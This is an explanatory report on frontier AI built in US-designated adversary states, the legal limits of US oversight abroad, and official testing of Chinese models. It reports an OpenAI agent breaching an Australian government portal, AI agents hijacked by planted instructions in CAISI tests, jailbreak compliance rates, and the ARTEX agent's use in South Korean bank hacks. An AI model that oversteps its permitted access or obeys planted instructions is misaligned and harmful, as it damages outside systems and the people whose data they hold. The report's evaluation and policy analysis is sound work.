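# Frontier AI in adversary states and the limits of US oversight abroad

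## What counts as an adversary state, frontier AI and US oversight

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, work under a mixture of state law, voluntary commitments and federal pressure. US regulations list China as a "foreign adversary". Its developers work under Chinese law, and US authorities have few ways to compel them to act.

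### Models, training and compute

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input into an output. During training, the developer feeds the model text in fragments called tokens, has it predict the next one, and adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. One hundred tokens make about 75 English words (Meduza, *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, 2026). Further training on instructions, graded answers and practical tasks then turns the model into an assistant, or an agent that can carry out long jobs by itself.

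All of this takes compute, meaning computing power, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running the finished model takes far fewer operations per token, about two per active parameter, but the total grows with the number of users.

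Who can run a model depends on who holds the weights. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, so the developer can monitor its use, refuse requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without an internet connection and retrain it for other purposes, and the developer cannot recall it. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party contrasted open-weight models with telecoms equipment and drones, which an owner can at least find and remove.

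It also helps to distinguish development from deployment. Development is training and the testing that goes with it. Deployment can mean internal use by the developer's staff, hosted access for customers, release of the weights, or use by armed forces. A rule that applies only when a product goes on public sale misses internal use and may also miss military use.

American policymakers have defined "frontier" models in different ways. California's law uses training compute, covering developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about eight times the figure in the example above. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 uses capability. It directed federal agencies to devise a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The difference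 matters abroad because outsiders can seldom verify how much compute a Chinese company used for training, but they can download an open-weight model and measure what it does.

### The countries on the adversary list

"Foreign adversary" is a legal label with a fairly narrow purpose. It comes from Executive Order 13873 of 2019, on the security of the supply chain for information and communications technology. The order rests on emergency economic powers that Congress gave the president (50 U.S.C. 1701, as cited by CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations). The Commerce Department named the adversaries in January 2021. According to Houck (2021), in *Commerce Identifies Five Countries and One Individual as "Foreign Adversaries"*, the designation brings certain technology transactions linked to those countries under the order.

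The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, currently lists China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro as foreign adversaries. The Commerce Secretary can revise the list, and changes take effect on publication. The list applies only to the executive order and the rules under it, so it does not ban trade in general or give any US agency authority over a company in Shenzhen or Moscow.

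Other regulations have their own lists. The Justice Department's rules on transfers of sensitive data list six "countries of concern": the same five states, plus Venezuela as a country. Export-control law uses Country Group D:5, a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The lists overlap heavily, but a company can fall under one and not another.

### Who builds what

China is the only listed country with developers near the frontier, and it has several. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are young companies that do little besides AI. Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, makes the GLM models and is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. The House Homeland Security Committee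 said the leading developers were running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

People disagree about how close China is to the United States in frontier AI. In June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, while sceptics answered that China lacks the chips and data to compete at the very top.

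Russia's position is much weaker than its officials suggest. In July 2026, Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the State Duma's information policy committee, described a race between three countries, with Russia as the third. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that claim alongside tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which found that the models of Yandex, T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the retailer Wildberries all build on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex acknowledges this in its documentation and says that starting from Qwen's weights instead of random ones cut a full training cycle by an order of magnitude. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, T-Bank puts the saving at up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch.

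The exception is GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. In an interview with TNGlobal, Anton Frolov, Sber's head of generative AI development, discussed the bank's decision to build its own model from scratch and praised Chinese companies for making open models competitive. GigaChat's developers have named DeepSeek's V3 as an inspiration. In Novaya Gazeta's tests, GigaChat failed at fairly basic tasks.

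Meduza reported that Yandex's own models processed 54% of tokens on its cloud platform for businesses in the first half of 2026. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek processed 21.2% and 13.5%, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, processed 7.5%. These shares probably understate Russia's dependence on China, because the 54% is counted as Russian even though Yandex starts training from Qwen's weights. The figures also show that an American model is in use in Russia, even though many American companies have left the country.

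Money and hardware explain most of the gap. bne IntelliNews put the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5bn to $2.5bn, against at least $635bn in capital spending (a broader category) planned by four American companies for 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* reports that Russian imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although that figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips.

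Russia's first federal AI law, in force since 1 September 2026, allows for this dependence. It creates a category of "sovereign" models, which a Russian developer must control throughout their life and be able to reproduce in full. A looser category of "national" models may contain foreign components under open licences. Models in both categories must pass a state check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

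Iran has a national AI strategy, which followed a 2021 directive from Ali Khamenei, then its supreme leader. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a report by the security company Recorded Future on the first half of 2026, judges that sanctions and isolation have held Iran back. In March 2025, officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform that used open-source technology and domestic infrastructure. The head of the institute behind it told reporters, "We are not taking any API from any foreign platform," according to Biometric Update (an API lets software call a hosted model). The official timetable, in CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, included a large Persian language model and set the platform's final release for March 2026. Iran was in the middle of a war and an 88-day internet blackout that month.

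Recorded Future collected cases of Iranian hackers using Google's Gemini to write and debug malicious tools, and ChatGPT to research industrial control systems and translate text. The Iranian state relies on Russian facial recognition and Chinese cameras and network equipment for surveillance. Hosted American models are risky for the hackers because the provider can see what they are doing. Leeron Walter of the data protection company Teramind told Fortune (2026) that a sanctioned state is safer with downloaded models such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek, which it can run offline and retrain without guardrails.

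Evidence about North Korea is thin, and much of it comes from state media or South Korean intelligence. Kim Il Sung University has an AI institute that studies ChatGPT, though The Korea Times (2025) noted that it was unclear whether its researchers could use the service directly. The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI* reported that in June 2025 the university announced that it aimed to use GPT technology to replace even intellectual labour. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reported that South Korean intelligence experts have seen signs of North Korean hackers picking targets with generative AI, and of interest in a home-grown system. None of this amounts to a frontier model, and NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argued in June 2026 that the leadership treats AI mainly as a tool of national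 development.

For US policy, the development of frontier AI in adversary states is almost entirely a question about China. Its use is a wider question, partly because open weights are available from both China and the United States.

### Oversight of American developers in December 2026

No federal statute requires developers to submit models for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added or renewed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can test the models' underlying capabilities.

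The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described it as a voluntary framework for engagement with developers before broader release. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before that release. The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted on Mondaq, a legal commentary site).

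The practice may not be as voluntary as the text. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration was giving approvals. The administration completed the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders cannot determine how voluntary the system is without the framework's text. Still, American companies have good reason to comply even with requests described as voluntary, because the government can create difficulties for them in many other ways.

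A third layer consists of promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no enforcement mechanism; "morally binding" is Trump's phrase. In December, the companies (with SpaceX replacing its subsidiary xAI) agreed to form safety monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

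Binding duties on AI developers come from state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

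Congress could go further but has not. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By 4 December there were also three proposals that were more ambitious, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and also cover internal deployment, though most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

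### Why these powers stop at the border

All of these arrangements, including the informal ones, work because the developer has offices, staff, bank accounts and customers within reach in the United States. Lawyers describe the problem with foreign developers by dividing jurisdiction into the power to make rules, the power to hear cases and the power to enforce. A legislature can write rules for conduct abroad that has effects at home, and Congress has often done so, though whether the state AI laws extend that far is a separate question. The power to enforce rules abroad is more restricted. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, which in practice usually means the other state must consent.

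US officials have no right to enter and inspect a data centre in Beijing or Hangzhou, and China would treat an attempt as a violation of its sovereignty. CAISI's pre-release testing does not solve this problem, because it depends on developers submitting their models voluntarily.

A subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify, is enforced by the threat of punishment for contempt of court. A US court must first have jurisdiction over the company, which generally requires some deliberate connection with the United States, and must then have assets or people within its reach to punish. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations in China, even those willing to comply, to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

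If a company fined by a US authority has property in the United States, a court can order its seizure. If it has none, the authority would have to ask a Chinese court to collect the money, and courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. The US Supreme Court took this view of foreign penal laws as early as 1825, in *The Antelope*. A laboratory with no American assets would leave a $1 million fine unpaid unless it decided that access to the American market was worth paying for.

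Chinese AI developers differ in how exposed they are to US authorities. Alibaba listed its shares in New York in 2014, and ByteDance built TikTok into a large American business, while a smaller laboratory may only post its model weights online for anyone to download. US authorities can seize or restrict a developer's assets and business in the United States, but that does not let them enter the sites where it trains its models.

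## Why US policymakers worry about AI built abroad

Since US authorities cannot license or inspect a laboratory in Beijing, American policymakers have to judge from outside how its models might affect the United States. American companies could depend on Chinese models, criminals could misuse them, and the models' answers could spread the views of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Some officials also fear that a small lead in AI could quickly grow into a large one, or that a foreign developer could lose control of its system. There is plenty of evidence that American companies use Chinese models, but very little about accidents in Chinese laboratories.

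### Dependence on Chinese models

US companies could become dependent on a Chinese AI model that is free to download, costs little to run and performs nearly as well as the best American ones. As they build products around it, their software, tests and staff habits gradually adapt to that one model. The developer, or the Chinese government, can then charge more, tighten the licence or withhold the next version from foreign users.

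The Republican chairmen of two House committees made this case in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the joint report of November 2026. Their investigation began that April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen asked both companies about their use of Chinese models, their reasons for choosing them and their contacts with the developers, according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb had drawn attention in October 2025, when its chief executive said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

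The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner added DoorDash, the food delivery platform, in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American frontier developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether US policy on open-weight models gave American companies a real alternative to cheap Chinese ones.

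The committees reached five findings. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the main figures behind them:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year.
2. Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.
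3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories.
4. Beijing deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have started to charge for what they gave away.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

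Download counts are a less informative measure of use than evidence from companies, since one copy may serve millions of customers or none. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures would have missed both companies.

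As evidence of Beijing's intentions, the committees cite a directive from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That aim is common, since most governments with a technology industry would like it to have influence abroad. The committees also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This phrase closely matches the committees' theory, but it is an academic description, not an order to companies. The evidence of a change in commercial terms is firmer, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

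The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese AI with that of Huawei equipment and DJI drones. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. DJI's cheap drones spread similarly among police departments, farmers and the operators of power grids and pipelines before the federal government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, and the Anysphere case partly supports them, because customers may not know that a product uses a Chinese model.

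The comparison is weaker in other respects. A carrier with Huawei equipment relies on the manufacturer for spare parts and software updates. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does next, and the committees accept that hosting it in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Beijing could still withhold the next version. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. At least for DoorDash, replacing Chinese models would be a much smaller problem than removing Huawei equipment from a telephone network.

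### Misuse by third parties

A criminal or a spy can use a foreign model against American targets without any help from its developer. US policymakers worry that Chinese models refuse fewer harmful requests, and that US authorities cannot order a Chinese developer to cut a user off or hand over records. NIST's September 2025 study, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, tested a common jailbreaking technique, which phrases requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. With this technique, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The models have since become better at hacking. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai can build complete cyber exploits by itself.

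The chairmen's main example is South Korea, where someone broke into several financial companies in late September and early October 2026 and stole customer data. The attacker got in through a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile work system for employees at another. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least 68,000 people were affected. Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000, Shinhan Bank about 25,000, and KB Kookmin Bank 119.

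The main public account of the attacker's methods is CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The American security company linked the attacks to a single internet address and found that the attacker had left folders on the servers open to anyone. According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the folders held a working copy of ARTEX, an AI agent for penetration testing (mock attacks meant to find security holes). ARTEX was set to use DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash as its main language model. The folders also held session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and signs that the attacker had used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6.

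The evidence linking the attacks to a Chinese tool and a Chinese model is therefore fairly firm, though it rests largely on one company's analysis. The evidence linking them to a person in China is weaker. CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and did not attribute the attacks to any known group. In one session the user asked Claude for a CV that gave an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province. The same user had earlier entered a birth date that would make them 19 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of them used to hide the attacker's traces. As of 8 October nobody had been charged (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was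 not familiar with the case and that China opposed hacking.

On the available evidence, a ban on Chinese models might have changed the attacker's choice of software and little else. ARTEX has no language model of its own and can connect to ChatGPT or Claude as easily as to DeepSeek, as Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) explains. The attacker also used American products in the same campaign, and asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. A model's origin matters more after an attack, because a US court can order Anthropic to produce account records but has no comparable power over DeepSeek.

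Weak defences also played a part. South Korea's chief financial regulator told parliament that "even in some very basic areas, our response has been inadequate". The developer of ARTEX, an engineer who uses the name Autumn, said it was meant for security testing and stopped publishing the code, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Autumn could not recall existing copies, however. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second campaign, this one for spying, that combined the tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

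### Censorship and state narratives

According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the House select committee accused DeepSeek in an earlier report of covertly shaping its answers to fit CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee's wider fear is that training builds these answers into the model's weights, so an American company that uses the model in its own product will pass them on to customers under an American brand.

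Discussions of the evidence usually start with CAISI's study, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives. That difference is large, but the ratio does not measure how often a user would meet such an answer, and the American models echoed some of the narratives too. The study's sponsor also had a stake in the result. CAISI was responding to a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The models tested are now old, since DeepSeek had reached version 4.1 by the autumn of 2026.

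In more recent tests cited by the House committees, independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, as Bot Mutiny reported. If the finding holds up, political training can affect work that has nothing to do with politics, and a company testing the model on ordinary prompts would not notice. Sabotage is one possible explanation, but a developer who trains a model to avoid certain subjects may also unintentionally make it worse at any task that mentions them.

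The concern hardly applies to many commercial uses. Few Airbnb guests ask a booking assistant about Taiwan, and a company that has the model's weights can retrain it on its own data. The risk is greater where people use a model to learn about the world, as in search, schools and news. It is greater still outside the United States, where users may have fewer affordable alternatives.

### A lead that could compound

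Developers already use AI to write code and help design the next generation of models. If that work speeds up AI research, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, a country that is slightly ahead could widen its lead. In the full form of this process, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, judges that this is not yet possible but may be near.

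A simple calculation shows why a short lead might matter so much. Measure progress in years of research at the pace before AI gave much help. Suppose that AI multiplies the pace by s, and that a rival follows the same path τ years behind. The distance between the two is then roughly:

G ≈ s × τ

With a six-month lag and no speed-up (s = 1), the leader is half a year of research ahead. If AI quadruples the pace (s = 4), the same lag puts the leader two years of research ahead, measured at the original pace. The research gap keeps growing if s keeps rising.

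There is some evidence that AI progress has started to speed up. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At that rate, a six-month lead would represent about as much progress as a one-year lead did at the earlier pace.

The argument could fail if each advance makes further research harder, cancelling out the extra speed. It could also fail for lack of chips, because experiments need them and a thousand automated researchers cannot do much while they wait for the same cluster. A chip shortage would probably favour the United States, which has far more chips, but nobody knows how long that advantage would last. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 put US computing power at 3 to 17 times what Chinese companies can use, depending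 on how firmly Washington enforces its controls and how fast Chinese chip production grows.

Copying may be the biggest obstacle to the argument that an AI lead compounds. Reproducing a result is usually quicker than discovering it, so a rival that learns from published papers, downloaded weights or distillation can shorten its delay (τ) while the leader increases its own speed-up (s). The House chairmen point out that Z.ai's open-weight model matched the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview five months after Mythos Preview was judged too dangerous for general release. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. If the lead were already compounding, the same delay should leave a rival further behind each year, but a Chinese developer seems to have caught up in the field that worries Washington most. A defender of the argument could answer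 that the speed-up is recent and that the best American models are not public.

Even a large lead in AI is of little use unless a country can use it to, say, strengthen its cyber defences or speed up economic growth before its rival catches up. Anthropic and many advocates of tight export controls think the United States has a limited window in which to use its advantage in compute, and that it can slow down for safety only if China does too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, plays down recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development.

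### Accidents in foreign laboratories

A developer can also do harm without intending any. A company under pressure to catch up might give a powerful agent internet access during testing and fail to notice when it breaks into outside systems. If the company is in China, US officials might first learn of the problem from the damage the agent causes. CAISI can download and test an open-weight model after its release, but that does not help with a system still inside the laboratory.

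US officials do not know how capable unreleased foreign AI systems are. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that American companies must have the best technology, since Chinese developers could privately have something very good. His warning did not include an estimate of how likely an accident is.

CAISI's 2025 study offers some indirect evidence on safety. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Because these agents were following an attacker's instructions, the test does not show how often an agent would go wrong by itself.

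The best-known accident of this kind involved an American company. In September 2026, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June. Australian officials have no right to enter OpenAI's laboratories, so they are in much the same position as US officials who worry about DeepSeek. If the danger grows with capability, the companies at the frontier are the most likely source of a serious accident, and most of those are American. US officials have more ways to find out about a problem at OpenAI and to press the company to fix it, but they may not act in time because federal testing of American models is voluntary.

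### Who gains from the alarm

Several of the people raising these concerns would profit from restrictions on Chinese models. American developers that sell access to closed models compete with free ones, and the House committees consulted frontier developers during their investigation. The report on the hacking abilities of Z.ai's model came from an American competitor, although NIST also identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The other side has commercial interests too. Huang argues that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance, and his company, Nvidia, wants to sell chips there.

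In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees acknowledged that US companies may choose Chinese models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more critical. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. The chairmen partly concede the companies' case, since the first remedy they list is an American programme to build open-weight models that can compete.

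Chinese commentators see the inquiry as a defence of American dominance. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the CCP-controlled Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the request politically driven. They said it reflected a deep worry about losing technological "hegemony" and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. China's commerce ministry objected similarly when Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, saying the measures interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global supply chains.

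Some of these commentators are fairly modest about China's position. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. He expects China to match or beat the United States in making practical AI affordable for widespread use. The House chairmen expect much the same, and call this a strategy to create dependence.

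## How foreign models are tested and compared with American ones

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), do most of the official testing of Chinese models. Neither can compel a Chinese developer to cooperate, so they rely mainly on published weights.

### Running a model without its developer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights, and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. Z.ai seems to serve its customers a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, so CAISI tested that version. It used the settings Z.ai recommends and, for mathematics, Z.ai's own prompt. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

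A mistake in the set-up can make a model look weaker than it is, and nobody from the developer is there to notice. To check its set-up, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published results, a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics contest, and reproduced Z.ai's scores.

CAISI then measures what the model can do in programming, science, mathematics and hacking. For longer tasks, it connects each model to a simple agent program that lets the model run commands and read the results, and it controls how many tokens each model may use. To test resistance to hijacking, it puts the agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, hides an attacker's instructions in some of them, and counts how often the agent follows them. To test safeguards, it gives the model harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.

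American developers run extra filters around their closed models. CAISI had these filters switched off for the capability tests and left them on for the hijacking and safeguard tests. It added no filters to the Chinese models, since a person running downloaded weights would not have any.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A score of 70% on one benchmark may be harder to reach than 95% on another. To combine them, CAISI uses a version of item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. The method takes the record of who answered which question correctly and estimates every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together. In CAISI's version the pupils are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

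p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has an even chance of solving it. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, and gives each field equal weight.

It then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91%. On a very hard task, the same 400 points raise a 1% chance to only about 9%.

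CAISI measures a foreign model's capability lag by finding the American model with a similar score and counting how many months earlier it was released.

### Results for three Chinese models

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The closest American match was GPT-5, from August 2025. V4 Pro scored 800 points, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

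DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 79% |
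| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School contest mathematics | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | School contest mathematics | Yes | 96% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School contest mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% |

V4 Pro trailed by 33 to 39 percentage points on the first three benchmarks and by seven or fewer on the rest. DeepSeek's technical report included none of the first three, but it could hardly have included PortBench, because CAISI built that benchmark and keeps it private.

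V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither significantly weaker on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

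GLM-5.2 did better on security tests than DeepSeek's 2025 results might have suggested. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. It then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks, and GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI asked it to build exploits as a technical task, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

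The third model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, went through a narrower test. Because of how it was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and shortly before its weights were due for release.

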